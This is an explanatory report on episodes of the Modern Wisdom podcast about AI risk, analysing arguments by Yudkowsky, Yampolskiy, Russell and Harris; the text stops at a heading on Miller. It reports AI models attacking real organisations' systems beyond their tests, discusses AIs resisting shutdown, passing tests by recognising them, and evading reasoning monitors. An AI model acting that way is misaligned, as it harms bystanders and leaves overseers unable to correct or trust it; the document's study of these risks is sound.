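# AI risk on the Modern Wisdom podcast

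## The podcast, its audience and its episodes on AI

Modern Wisdom is a long-form interview podcast that Chris Williamson, an Englishman born in 1988, has hosted since 2018. Most of its more than 1,100 episodes deal with psychology, self-improvement, relationships and culture. At least ten feature guests known for their work on advanced artificial intelligence or on wider threats to humanity's future, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

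Williamson has no technical background. He studied business and international marketing at Newcastle University, began promoting nightclubs while he was a student, and in 2015 appeared on the first series of *Love Island*, a British reality dating show. He has said that he felt out of place there and that the experience led him to a long period of self-examination. He started the podcast three years later. Jorgenson, in *Self-reinvention & building leverage in podcasts with Chris Williamson*, describes him as still running the club business when the podcast had passed 400 episodes.

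New episodes come out on Mondays, Thursdays and Saturdays. Williamson usually talks with one guest for one to three hours. Podurama's *Modern Wisdom podcast* lists seventeen episodes from August and September 2025, which average about an hour and three quarters and range from 67 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. Williamson steers these conversations fairly firmly. After the episode with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for some twenty years, foyle, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, praised Williamson for keeping the conversation on track.

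The show's tone is practical. Williamson's Apple Podcasts listing, *Modern Wisdom*, opens with the words "Life is hard. This podcast will help" and advertises guests including the endurance athlete David Goggins, the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. This is an unusual setting for an episode about human extinction. In August 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, came on to discuss AI safety. *Modern Wisdom*, an episode list from Shortform, a company that sells summaries, places his episode between one on how much IQ matters and one on why people don't really pursue happiness. An episode on UFOs followed a week later.

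### Three terms

The AI episodes rely on a few terms. One is *superintelligence*, which means an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, including science, planning and persuasion. An AI that was very good only at chess or writing code would not qualify.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Williamson's notes for the Russell episode, Modern Wisdom (2021), say: "Programming machines to do what we want them to is a challenge." The notes add that mistakes become grave once the machine is superintelligent and has no regard for human wellbeing. Some people use the word more broadly. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, describes the problem as ensuring that the actions of advanced AIs match humans' interests. An AI that faithfully carried out a dictator's wishes would be aligned in the first sense but not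 the second, because it would be terrible for everybody else. This report uses the first, narrower sense.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore qualify even if it didn't kill everyone. A war that killed half the world's people would fall short of an existential catastrophe if the survivors could eventually rebuild. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed how much of humanity's future such a catastrophe could destroy when he appeared on Clearer Thinking, a podcast whose host, Spencer Greenberg, has been a guest on Modern Wisdom. Ord said that humanity has existed for at least 200,000 years and could last hundreds of thousands or millions more, perhaps even the billion or so for which the Earth will stay habitable.

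### The audience

The audience has grown enormously, though the figures come in several different units.

By December 2021 the podcast had 30 million downloads across 400 episodes. Jorgenson, writing at about the same time, reports 4 to 5 million listens a month and places it among the most popular podcasts in Britain. He is sympathetic to the show, having already been a guest, and he returned in April 2026 to talk about Elon Musk. If "listens" means downloads, six or seven months at that rate would equal the show's entire total since 2018. Either the show grew very quickly in 2021 or the monthly figure also includes YouTube.

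By August 2026, published accounts put downloads at more than a billion, a figure that warrants some caution. Growing from 30 million to a billion in 56 months takes an average of about 17 million downloads a month, roughly four times the rate Jorgenson reported. A show growing this fast could manage that, particularly with a back catalogue of a thousand episodes still drawing listeners. But the total could also include video plays, as the YouTube channel had passed a billion views by December 2025.

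The YouTube subscriber count is easier to follow, partly because Williamson names question-and-answer episodes after the milestones. Shortform lists a "3.5M" episode on 19 April 2025 and a "3.7M" one on 26 July. The channel had over four million subscribers in December 2025. By November 2026 it had 4.51 million subscribers and about 1.32 billion views, a gain of roughly a million subscribers in the nineteen months since April 2025.

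It is tempting to add these numbers together, and it would be a mistake, because each one counts something else:

- A *download* is a request for an audio file. Under the podcast industry's usual rules, a device must fetch at least a minute of audio, and repeat requests within a day count once. Podcast apps often fetch new episodes automatically, so some downloads never reach anyone's ears.
- A *view* is a play of a video on YouTube. The channel's total covers everything on it, short clips included, and the same person can supply many views.
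- A *subscriber* is an account whose owner once pressed a button. It costs nothing, and the owner may not have watched anything for years.

Downloads and views are only loose measures of an episode's *reach*, meaning how many people were exposed to it, because the same person can be counted more than once. Someone who subscribes on YouTube, watches the first half of an episode there and finishes it on a podcast app adds one subscriber, one view and one download.

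Everything-PR's *Chris Williamson* (2026), a profile on a public-relations trade site, calls Modern Wisdom a top-five podcast globally. That ranking means little without a named chart and a date, because podcast charts differ by platform and country and can change daily.

Much less is clear about who the listeners are than about how many plays they generate, and solid public figures on their age, sex and country are hard to find. Audible's *16 Brutal Life Lessons for Ambitious People* (2026), which has the notes for eight episodes from March and April 2026, lists sponsors selling gym clothes, a muscle-building app, supplements, blood tests and alcohol-free beer. Many of the episodes cover masculinity and dating from a man's perspective. A reasonable guess is that the audience is health-conscious and includes a lot of men. However, sponsors only indicate whom advertisers hope to reach, which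 is weaker evidence than a survey of listeners.

### The episodes on AI and existential risk

The table gives the relevant episodes up to July 2026.

| Episode | Guest | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| #179 | Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on preventing global catastrophes | June 2020 | Self-development and its place in improving civilisation |
| #348 | Daniel Schmachtenberger | July 2021 | Global catastrophic risk |
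| #364 | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | 28 August 2021 | How to give machines goals safely |
| #512 | Will MacAskill, philosopher | about August 2022 (estimate) | Humanity's long-run future |
| #650 | Geoffrey Miller, evolutionary psychologist | July 2023 | The dangers of AI and the ethics of building it |
| #803 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | about June 2024 (estimate) | Life after AI has solved humanity's practical problems |
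| #979 | Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | 11 August 2025 | AI safety, China and jobs |
| #1011 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | 25 October 2025 | Why superhuman AI would kill everyone |
| #1079 | Tristan Harris, technology ethicist | 2 April 2026 | AI companies, rogue AI and loss of control |
| #1122 | Robert Wright, author | 11 July 2026 | AI as a stage of evolution, and its risks |

The two dates are rough estimates based on the podcast's regular schedule of three episodes a week. Counting forward from Russell's episode puts MacAskill's in August 2022, and counting back from #925, released on 7 April 2025, puts Bostrom's in late June 2024. The same method gives the correct date for Wright's episode, which came out 39 episodes and exactly 13 weeks after #1083, released on 11 April 2026.

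The first row is a borderline case. Schmachtenberger's field is catastrophic risk, but Williamson writes in his notes for the episode, *Reality, Meaning & Self-Development*, that he wanted to find out where self-development and personal agency fit into his guest's picture of civilisation. He calls the result a "change of pace". The show first covered AI risk as a subject in its own right fourteen months later, in the episode with Russell.

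The notes are useful for dates and topics, but Williamson writes them to attract listeners. For example, he writes in the Russell notes that the guest's textbook is used in "hundreds of countries", although there are only about 195.

Ten episodes out of 1,122 is 0.9%. Leaving out the episodes with Schmachtenberger and MacAskill, whose subjects are wider than AI, leaves seven, or 0.6%. The total is accurate to within a few episodes. Play Podcasts' *Modern Wisdom*, a directory page, showed 1,095 in May 2026, which roughly matches the episode numbering, and Podurama's feed count is only two behind the numbers in the titles. The count of ten is a minimum because the show, at its usual pace, would have reached about #1185 by early December 2026, and any AI episodes among those last sixty or so are not included.

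The share of episodes on AI risk has also risen over the eight years. Six of the ten are among the first 923 episodes, or about 0.65%, and the other four are among the 199 from April 2025 to July 2026, or 2%. Four is a small number, and one episode more or less would change the rate considerably, but Williamson seems to have gone from treating AI risk as an occasional curiosity to returning to it every few months. Even in the later period, there were about fifty episodes on other subjects for each one on AI risk.

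AI also comes up in other episodes, usually as a tool or a business story. According to Shortform's list, the 2025 guests included Rick Beato on AI-generated music, MacKenzie Price on schools that teach with AI, and the investor Joe Lonsdale on autonomous weapons. Counting every interview that mentions AI would raise the share considerably, but the share would no longer measure how often listeners hear that AI might end in catastrophe.

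Publishing schedules explain some of the guest list. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 and Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* in March 2024. Yudkowsky's episode shares its title with the subtitle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Nate Soares had published the month before. Williamson needs guests three times a week, and long interviews help authors promote their books, so the timing of an AI episode may reflect publishers' schedules more than any rise in his alarm about AI.

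### Bostrom, Patel and Wright

Bostrom did more than almost anyone to popularise the word "superintelligence", with his 2014 book of that name. His Modern Wisdom episode, *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?*, is mostly about what happens if AI turns out well, rather than its dangers. The episode notes on Mofibo, a Danish audiobook service, list a "perfectly solved world" and whether utopia or catastrophe is more likely among the topics. He argues, as he does at length in *Deep Utopia*, that if machines could do everything people now do, and do it better, people would have to find purpose in something other than being needed. At 1 hour 28 minutes, the episode is one of the show's shorter conversations.

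Patel's episode focused more on the present. According to Shortform's summary, he and Williamson asked why AI can master hard intellectual work but still struggle with basic physical tasks. They then discussed white-collar jobs, the opacity of advanced systems, the use of AI for authoritarian control, and the rivalry between the United States and China.

Wright covered more topics than either. Shortform's *Is AI The Next Stage Of Human Evolution?* (2026) is the fullest account of the conversation, but it is machine-written, so it is a better guide to his themes than to his wording. He expects the first harm to be social, with jobs disappearing faster than families and institutions can adapt, and he wants slower deployment for that reason. He also takes seriously the prospect of self-replicating AI hackers that disable infrastructure, and of AI-assisted bioweapons. He argues that arms control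 is harder for AI than for older weapons because a country can make advances in secret and spread them quickly. He asks for "cognitive empathy", the ability to understand a rival's point of view without having to like the rival, because Washington and Beijing both lose if an uncontrolled race ends badly.

Wright is less gloomy than Yudkowsky about the eventual outcome. He thinks a superintelligence might treat people well if it came to see that sentient beings matter morally, much as humans spare dogs despite having complete power over them. The comparison is only weakly reassuring, given how humans treat pigs. He also relayed a prediction from the computing pioneer Ed Fredkin that a superintelligence might ignore humans, who would be as irrelevant to it as squirrels are to people.

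### The missing Yampolskiy episode

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that no method can keep a superintelligence reliably under human control, would fit among these guests, but searches found no Modern Wisdom episode with him, so he is not in the table. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* records him saying that if people create general superintelligences, he sees no good long-term outcome for humanity. In September, he told Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification (2026) that he had needed almost a decade of work on the problem to accept that he was not going to control such machines. Modern Wisdom has more than 1,100 episodes, so the searches may have missed an appearance, but for now his case against control has to come from these other interviews and his own writing.

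## Can a superintelligence be controlled? Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and Russell

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell all believe that a machine much smarter than people could wipe them out. They disagree about whether anyone could build one safely. Yudkowsky thinks it is possible in principle, but that humanity would get it wrong on the first attempt and wouldn't survive to make a second. Yampolskiy thinks no amount of work would make one safe. Russell, the most hopeful of the three, thinks AI researchers have been giving machines goals in the wrong way and that a better way exists.

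### Yudkowsky's argument

A timestamped machine summary of Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025) gives the order of Yudkowsky's argument. Some of his words are quoted on LessWrong, in a reply to foyle's comment about the episode. The person replying used an AI to extract them from a transcript, so they may contain errors. In one quote, Yudkowsky says he has left himself "a line of defeat", but he almost certainly said "a line of retreat", since he wrote an essay called *Leave a Line of Retreat* about making it easier to change one's mind.

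The argument begins with how companies make AI systems. Engineers decide what each part of an ordinary program does. A language model instead starts as billions of arbitrary numbers, which a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly nudges in whatever direction improves the model's score. Engineers choose the data and the scoring but not what ends up inside the model, and they mostly can't read it. Yudkowsky says companies grow their AIs, or rather build the farm equipment that grows the crop.

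Yudkowsky knows that many listeners stop following the argument here, because they think of an AI as "a more powerful toaster oven" and can't see how it could want anything. He and Nate Soares answer in their book that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want. Lawfare's review describes their analogy with evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream and Doritos. Training might likewise select for helpful, honest behaviour and still leave an AI with strange goals that appear only in new surroundings.

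On Modern Wisdom, Yudkowsky used chatbots to make the point. Some have drawn users into delusions, and when a friend tells the user to get some sleep, the chatbot explains why the friend isn't worth listening to. He compares this to a thermostat holding a room at one temperature, but concedes that nobody knows whether the chatbot has a real preference or is making any plans.

That is a large concession, because a system can pursue a goal without resisting being shut off. A thermostat, for example, corrects the temperature but won't stop anyone from taking it off the wall. The chatbot examples show that companies get behaviour they never asked for, but they don't show that AIs have stable goals and will defend them. The goals might also be less alien than the evolutionary story suggests, since language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including moral views. However, a system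 can know what people value without valuing it.

Yudkowsky used to think that a smart enough AI would work out the right thing to do and do it. He now sees no rule connecting intelligence to kindness. He also doesn't expect an AI to accept correction once it is smarter than its makers. He thinks it would refuse a pill that replaced its goals with human ones, because taking the pill would make its present goals less likely to be achieved.

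Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to want its own hardware, because people can switch off a machine that runs in their data centres. Until it has that hardware, he expects it to behave well enough that nobody switches it off. He argues that a machine could build self-replicating, solar-powered factories, and gives grass as an existing example.

His theory is hard to test because it predicts that a dangerous AI will behave well while it still depends on humans, so it fits good behaviour as well as bad. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are hardly neutral, since they published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and open it by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. But the theory does imply that good behaviour should break down when an AI gets a real chance to escape control, and researchers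 can look for early signs of this by giving weaker models what seem to be such chances.

Yudkowsky then gives three ways in which an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone:

- It could do so as a side effect. Factories that keep doubling in number would eventually overheat the planet or block out the sun.
- It could use people as material, burning organic matter for a quick supply of energy or taking the atoms for something else.
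- It could remove a threat, since people have nuclear weapons and might build a rival superintelligence.

The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is that there are no retries. Early aviators crashed, sometimes fatally, and others learned from the wreckage. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment the same way if they had unlimited attempts. But he argues that a failed attempt to align a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it, and that AI capabilities are improving far faster than the methods for aligning them.

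Yudkowsky is confident about the outcome, but not about how or when it will happen. He says nobody can predict where each molecule in a warming ice cube will go, but anybody can predict that the ice will melt. His prediction about superintelligence is conditional on its being built with "anything remotely like current methods", and Soares attached nearly the same condition on Clearer Thinking. The analogy is a useful reply to people who think an unpredictable future rules out firm predictions. But physicists trust the forecast about ice because they have a well-tested theory of heat and have seen a lot of ice melt, and nobody has a comparable theory or body of observations for superintelligence.

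### The ship, the time portal and the orangutans

Much of the episode relies on comparisons. In one, Aztecs on the coast see a ship approaching that is bigger than any they could build. One of them works out how many warriors would fit on board and decides the Aztecs would win. Another wonders whether people with better ships might also have better weapons, perhaps magic sticks that make a noise and knock you over. The first objects that nobody knows how to make such a stick.

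The Aztec comparison is a good reply to critics who insist that Yudkowsky name the exact weapon an AI would use, because being unable to name it is no evidence of safety. It is much weaker evidence that the newcomers would win, or that they would want to. Guns did not defeat the Aztecs by themselves. Cortés had a huge number of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. The comparison also assumes that the ship carries conquerors, so the argument about training has to establish separately that an AI would have ambitions of that kind.

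The time portal analogy illustrates the size of the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Soldiers in 1825 are guarding a portal to 2025 and feel safe because so few men could fit through it. Then a tank rolls out, followed by somebody with a tactical nuclear weapon. Numbers and courage count for little against technology that is far enough ahead. But the tank depends on two centuries of experiments, mines and factories, and the labour of billions of people. A new superintelligence would have to get through something like that development quickly, whereas in the analogy it has already happened.

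Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to act quickly because it would think much faster than people do. He describes footage of a subway platform, filmed at about a thousand times normal speed, in which the people look almost like statues. At that ratio, a machine would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but cell cultures and steel mills would still run at their usual pace. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than people do, but nobody knows how many fewer, and how quickly it could act depends heavily on that number.

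Yudkowsky's orangutan analogy, the most persuasive of the three, is about motive. He says most people wish orangutans well, "But we've got to have our palm oil plantations," so people can harm them without hating them. But orangutans still exist, partly because some people spend time and money protecting them. A superintelligence that cared about humans even slightly might likewise leave them a reserve. Yudkowsky's conclusion that "everyone dies" therefore requires an AI that cares about people either not at all or too little to give up anything for them.

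### His remedy, and being wrong

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence should not be built. He wants an international treaty that includes the United States and China and stops AI capabilities from advancing, and he asks voters to press their representatives for one. He thinks many politicians feel free to talk about jobs but not about extinction. His precedent is nuclear war, which many people once thought inevitable. He thinks it didn't happen largely because the leaders who could have started one would have suffered personally. But a leader today can sincerely doubt that superintelligence would kill its owner, whereas no leader after Hiroshima doubted what the bomb did. Whether governments and companies would slow down is also uncertain.

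Yudkowsky also suggests why people inside the industry worry less than he does. He compares them to the makers of leaded petrol, who persuaded themselves that they were doing no harm and damaged millions of children's brains for a small gain in engine performance. He grants that people's motives are a separate matter from whether the argument that AI will cause extinction is sound. He is right to separate the two, because self-deception can explain an expert's error only if the expert is wrong.

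He told Williamson, "I'd love to be wrong." He says that he and his colleagues have arranged things so that he could recant at any moment without losing his livelihood, and that he has so far seen no reason to. That arrangement removes one common motive for stubbornness, but naming in advance the observation that would change his mind would be a stronger safeguard.

### Yampolskiy: no method will ever work

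In 2026 Yampolskiy argued on two other shows, Triggernometry and The Great Simplification, that superintelligence cannot be controlled. Yudkowsky wants more attempts than we will get, whereas Yampolskiy says that more time or money would make no difference.

One of his reasons is that people can't predict what a smarter system will do. He gives the example of a program that books flights. Its designers can list the ways it might fail, such as booking a departure after the traveller needs to arrive, and test for each. No such list exists for a system that invents new physics. He compares this to chess, where he can predict that a stronger player will beat him but not which moves that player will make.

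People also can't follow how such a system reaches its decisions. It contains an enormous grid of numbers, and a researcher who finds that one of them responds to faces still knows very little about the whole. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can verify that the system is safe without being able to predict or explain what it does, and that verification would have to cover everything it might later become, including after it rewrites itself or hackers take control of it. On Triggernometry he compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine, because one mistake "could be the last one".

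He doesn't think testing solves this problem. Developers modify or delete the models that fail their tests, which leaves the ones that pass, and some of those pass by recognising a test and behaving differently. Sealing a system off from the internet only delays the problem, because its operators have to read its output, and a clever enough system could use that output to manipulate them. Testing may also come too late if the system can already escape. Yampolskiy says he published a prediction of such escapes in 2012, and he regards the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as confirmation.

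Putting a wise machine in charge doesn't help either. If the system knows people better than they know themselves, they might let it decide everything and be happy with the results, but they would no longer be in control. He says humanity has never produced a reliably safe human either. It copes because people are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain one bad actor, but people would not have that equality with a superintelligence.

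All of this makes a good case that control would be very hard, but his perpetual motion comparison doesn't show that it's impossible. Perpetual motion would break a law of physics. The nearest equivalent in computing is Rice's theorem, which rules out any single method for determining, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. So there can be no universal safety checker, but the theorem leaves open whether someone could build one safe machine. Engineers already prove particular programs correct, usually by designing them so that a proof is feasible.

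The case for demanding zero mistakes for ever also depends on how the risk changes over time. If a superintelligence had a 1% chance of catastrophic failure every year, the chance of getting through a century would be about 37%, and over a long enough time failure would be practically certain. But if the risk began at 1% and halved each year because the system helped to make itself safer, the total risk over all future time would be under 2%. Yampolskiy has to show that the risk can't fall like that, and the fact that all software has bugs doesn't show it.

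His advice is to build only narrow AI, systems designed for one specific job, and to ban general superintelligence permanently. He points to protein folding, where a narrow system solved a major problem in biology and earned its makers a Nobel Prize. He would like to see similar systems tackle one disease at a time. The proposal is attractive but fits poorly with his own argument, because a superintelligent cancer researcher would be doing new science, which he says nobody can test in advance. Protein folding avoids this problem because laboratories can check a predicted shape against a real protein. The safer category may therefore be AI whose answers people can check, which would exclude some narrow systems.

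### Russell's uncertain machine

On Triggernometry, Yampolskiy said that nobody has produced "even a good blog post" on how to control a superintelligence. Russell has at least proposed a design, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In his notes for Modern Wisdom (2021), Williamson promises listeners this design as "Stuart's better solution for giving machines goals".

The usual method is to give a machine a fixed objective and have it score as highly as possible. The episode discusses one way this has already gone wrong, with AI systems manipulating people's preferences to make them more predictable. A social media feed scored on clicks does better when it can predict what users will click on. One way to make users easier to predict is to change what they like, and a feed can do this even if nobody at the company intended it.

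A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to resist being turned off. Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, gave the example on Clearer Thinking of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. Even without consciousness or a will to live, the robot would stop its owner from pressing the off button, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

Russell would change the machine's objective so that its only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from people's choices. Russell and colleagues worked out what this design implies for the off switch in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*.

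Suppose a machine has a plan that is worth 10 to its owner if the owner wants it and minus 10 if not, and the machine estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants it. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Switching itself off is worth 0. The machine could also announce the plan and leave the off switch within the owner's reach. An owner who knows what they want will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. The machine therefore leaves the switch alone, because the owner's decision to press it would show that the plan was unwanted.

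The main objection is that the machine's uncertainty runs out as it learns. The table repeats the calculation for a machine that has learned more and for an owner who makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| How sure the machine is that the owner wants the plan | Act at once | Wait, if the owner never errs | Wait, if the owner errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

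At 95% confidence, a machine with a fallible owner does better by going ahead without asking. Yudkowsky has made this objection in his own writing, under the name "fully updated deference". A defender of Russell could reply that overriding a muddled owner is fine if the machine really is right 95% of the time. The danger is that the machine's confidence is misplaced. If its model of human preferences leaves out something people care about, further observation may only make it surer of the wrong answer. The designers would have to get that model right at the start, which brings back Yudkowsky's problem of the first attempt.

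Russell's design also faces a practical difficulty. His episode came out fifteen months before ChatGPT, and his design assumes that engineers can write the machine's aim into it. The leading companies now train their systems with gradient descent instead, and nobody has shown how to make that reliably produce a machine with the aim he describes.

### What the disagreement turns on

The three disagree mainly about whether anyone could confirm that a machine that seemed to have Russell's aim really had it, before it became too powerful to correct. Russell's programme depends on confirming this, ideally by mathematical proof. Yudkowsky thinks people could learn how through many failures, if failure weren't fatal. Yampolskiy thinks people can never check a mind so far beyond their own. No superintelligence exists to test these views, but companies' attempts to understand and correct their current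 models give some indication.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In July, Anthropic had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The models had explained away strong evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

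The worst case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, it continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It had reasoned several times that its next step would work whether the target was real or simulated. A machine built as Russell proposes would have treated the same doubt as a reason to stop and ask. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a company it knew was real, assuming the exercise covered it. It did so much less often once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Ordinary training can evidently produce some deference, but not as reliably as Russell's proposal requires.

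Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts at concealment. This differs from Yudkowsky's picture of an AI with secret aims of its own, although harming bystanders while pursuing something else does fit his orangutan analogy.

Yampolskiy would find more support in what Anthropic missed. Its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious. One set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated, though other monitors would have caught it.

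Newer models also did better. In one re-creation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was a simulation, which this time was true. If the improvement is real, it shows that a company can reduce a fault after finding it. Yudkowsky would agree, but would add that Anthropic could try again because it had survived the failure.

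Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, provides evidence on whether people can understand these systems at all. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but has shifted towards work that could improve safety within months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) describes a similar turn at Google DeepMind, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Lindsey also worries that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so someone who reads only the text will miss more of what happens. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that inspect the model's internal activity directly.

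All this fits Yampolskiy's claim that people can't fully explain such systems, but a team may set aside a complete explanation because it is slow to produce, without thinking it impossible. Partial understanding might also be enough for control. A doctor can detect a fever without knowing how every cell in the body works, and a monitor might similarly detect deception. But an AI system might try to fool the monitor, which makes detection harder than in medicine, where patients don't usually try to hide a fever.

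## Competition, moral blame and future generations: Miller, Harris, Schmachtenberger and MacAskill

Suppose a company knows how to build a superintelligence safely but needs five more years, and a rival is two years from finishing an unsafe one. The company's knowledge won't help much if the rival finishes first. Tristan Harris, Daniel Schmachtenberger and Geoffrey Miller concentrate on this competitive pressure and what might relieve it. Will MacAskill is more concerned with the people who will live with the result, most of whom haven't been born.

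### An arms race over ploughs

Schmachtenberger's two Modern Wisdom episodes were mostly about how individuals should think and live. The first, in 2020, was about self-development, and the second, in 2021, was about "sensemaking", which means working out what is true when there is more information than anyone can check. The notes for the second episode (Modern Wisdom, 2021) also list whether humanity is too emotional to reach its potential, and when people should start trying to help the world in the course of their own development.

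Schmachtenberger makes his case about AI in later talks on other shows. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) connect AI to the *metacrisis*, the idea that many global threats share underlying causes and so cannot be solved one at a time. Schmachtenberger explains one of those causes with a thought experiment about the plough. Some peoples who hunt buffalo, protect the calves and believe in the animal's spirit don't want to castrate a bull and whip it all day to break up soil. Their neighbours do it, get a large surplus of food, raise more children, survive the bad years and win when the two groups fight. Schmachtenberger concludes that a technology which gives an advantage becomes "obligate", because anyone who refuses it eventually loses to someone who uses it.

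To illustrate the trap with invented scores, suppose each people scores 6 if neither ploughs. If only one ploughs, it scores 8 and conquers the other, which scores 1. If both plough, each scores 4, because the soil wears out and both armies grow without either gaining an edge. Ploughing is the better choice whether the neighbour holds back (8 against 6) or ploughs (4 against 1), so both plough and score 4 when they could have scored 6.

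Schmachtenberger thinks human-made problems generally come from people getting better at reaching goals without getting better at choosing them. He gives the example of an agency that fights hunger and keeps its budget by feeding more people each year. Fertilisers and pesticides help it do that, but they also create dead zones in the sea and kill pollinators. This can happen without anyone at the agency being wicked, because an official who refused to use the chemicals would miss the target.

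But people have sometimes solved one global problem without solving the rest. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. A defender of Schmachtenberger could reply that this was an easy case, since manufacturers had substitutes and the chemicals gave no country a military advantage. That's a fair reply, but it narrows the theory to problems where the harmful choice also gives one side power over the other. AI may well be one of them.

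### Harris: building what you fear

Harris made this argument on Modern Wisdom in April 2026, crediting Schmachtenberger with the example of the beaten ox. He had seen something similar as a design ethicist at Google in 2012 and 2013. Social media companies that might have preferred not to use autoplaying videos adopted them because they would otherwise lose their audiences to competitors that used them. StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* (2026), a machine transcript of the episode, records him describing the logic as "if I don't do it, I'll lose to the guy that will."

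Harris says Anthropic has the same problem. It wants to be the careful AI company, but if its models are weaker or later than its rivals', it loses users, investors and influence over government policy, and its caution protects nobody. Harris says that many people at the top of the industry think the technology is coming anyway, and that they had better build it before somebody worse does. They can sincerely fear the outcome and still help bring it about. He also cites an estimate by Stuart Russell that 2,000 times as much money goes into making AI powerful as into making it controllable.

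Harris doesn't think obedient machines would be enough either. He borrows the term "intelligence curse" from the writer Luke Drago, who modelled it on the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect their people because their money comes from oil. A government that got its money from data centres would have less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters, and strikes would give workers no leverage if nobody needed their labour. Managers, generals and presidents might each hand over decisions to an AI because it did the job better, until people had lost control without any machine having seized it. Harris mentions Norway, which shares its oil wealth through a public fund, as a way out. But Norway was already a well-run democracy when it found oil, so its example is harder to copy.

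He thinks the race would slow if everybody understood advanced AI as something its owner can't control. We can test this with the plough scores. Suppose two countries face the same choice over superintelligence, and any superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone, an outcome that scores 0.

| One country's choice | No risk, rival holds back | No risk, rival builds | 50% risk, rival holds back | 50% risk, rival builds |
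|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Build | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

With no risk, a country always does better by building. At a 50% risk, it does better by holding back if its rival does too (with these scores, the change comes at 25%), but it still does better by building if it expects the rival to build. So Harris is half right, in that fear makes an agreement worth keeping, but each side also has to know that the other is keeping it.

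Williamson asked Harris how anyone would know whether a country had signed an agreement to slow down and then carried on in secret. Harris compared the problem to controlling nuclear weapons. In the 1960s Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, said it was too late to stop them spreading, and that governments should have acted the day after the first test. Yet engineers and diplomats went on to develop monitoring satellites, networks that detect underground explosions, and international inspections. Harris thinks AI would also leave traces, because training a leading model takes huge clusters of chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few countries can make the most advanced chips. He pointed to proposals from RAND, a research organisation, and to chips that could report their location.

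The nuclear record partly supports him. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. But those efforts mostly kept a weapon from spreading after the superpowers had it. Nobody prevented its invention or stopped the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviets then secretly ran an enormous programme for nearly two decades. Harris praises Soviet and American cooperation against smallpox, but the Soviets later produced the smallpox virus as a weapon. India and Pakistan signed their water treaty in 1960, between wars, not during a shooting war as he says. It is still a decent example because it lasted through several later conflicts before India suspended it in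 2025.

AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the chips. Williamson also raised DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a strong model with much less computing power than its rivals used, and suggested that a processor the size of a room might one day be enough. Harris conceded that the need for large clusters may not last, but replied that people call verification impossible without spending even a month of serious effort on it. Monitoring that worked for only ten years would still be useful if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

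### Miller: making AI research shameful

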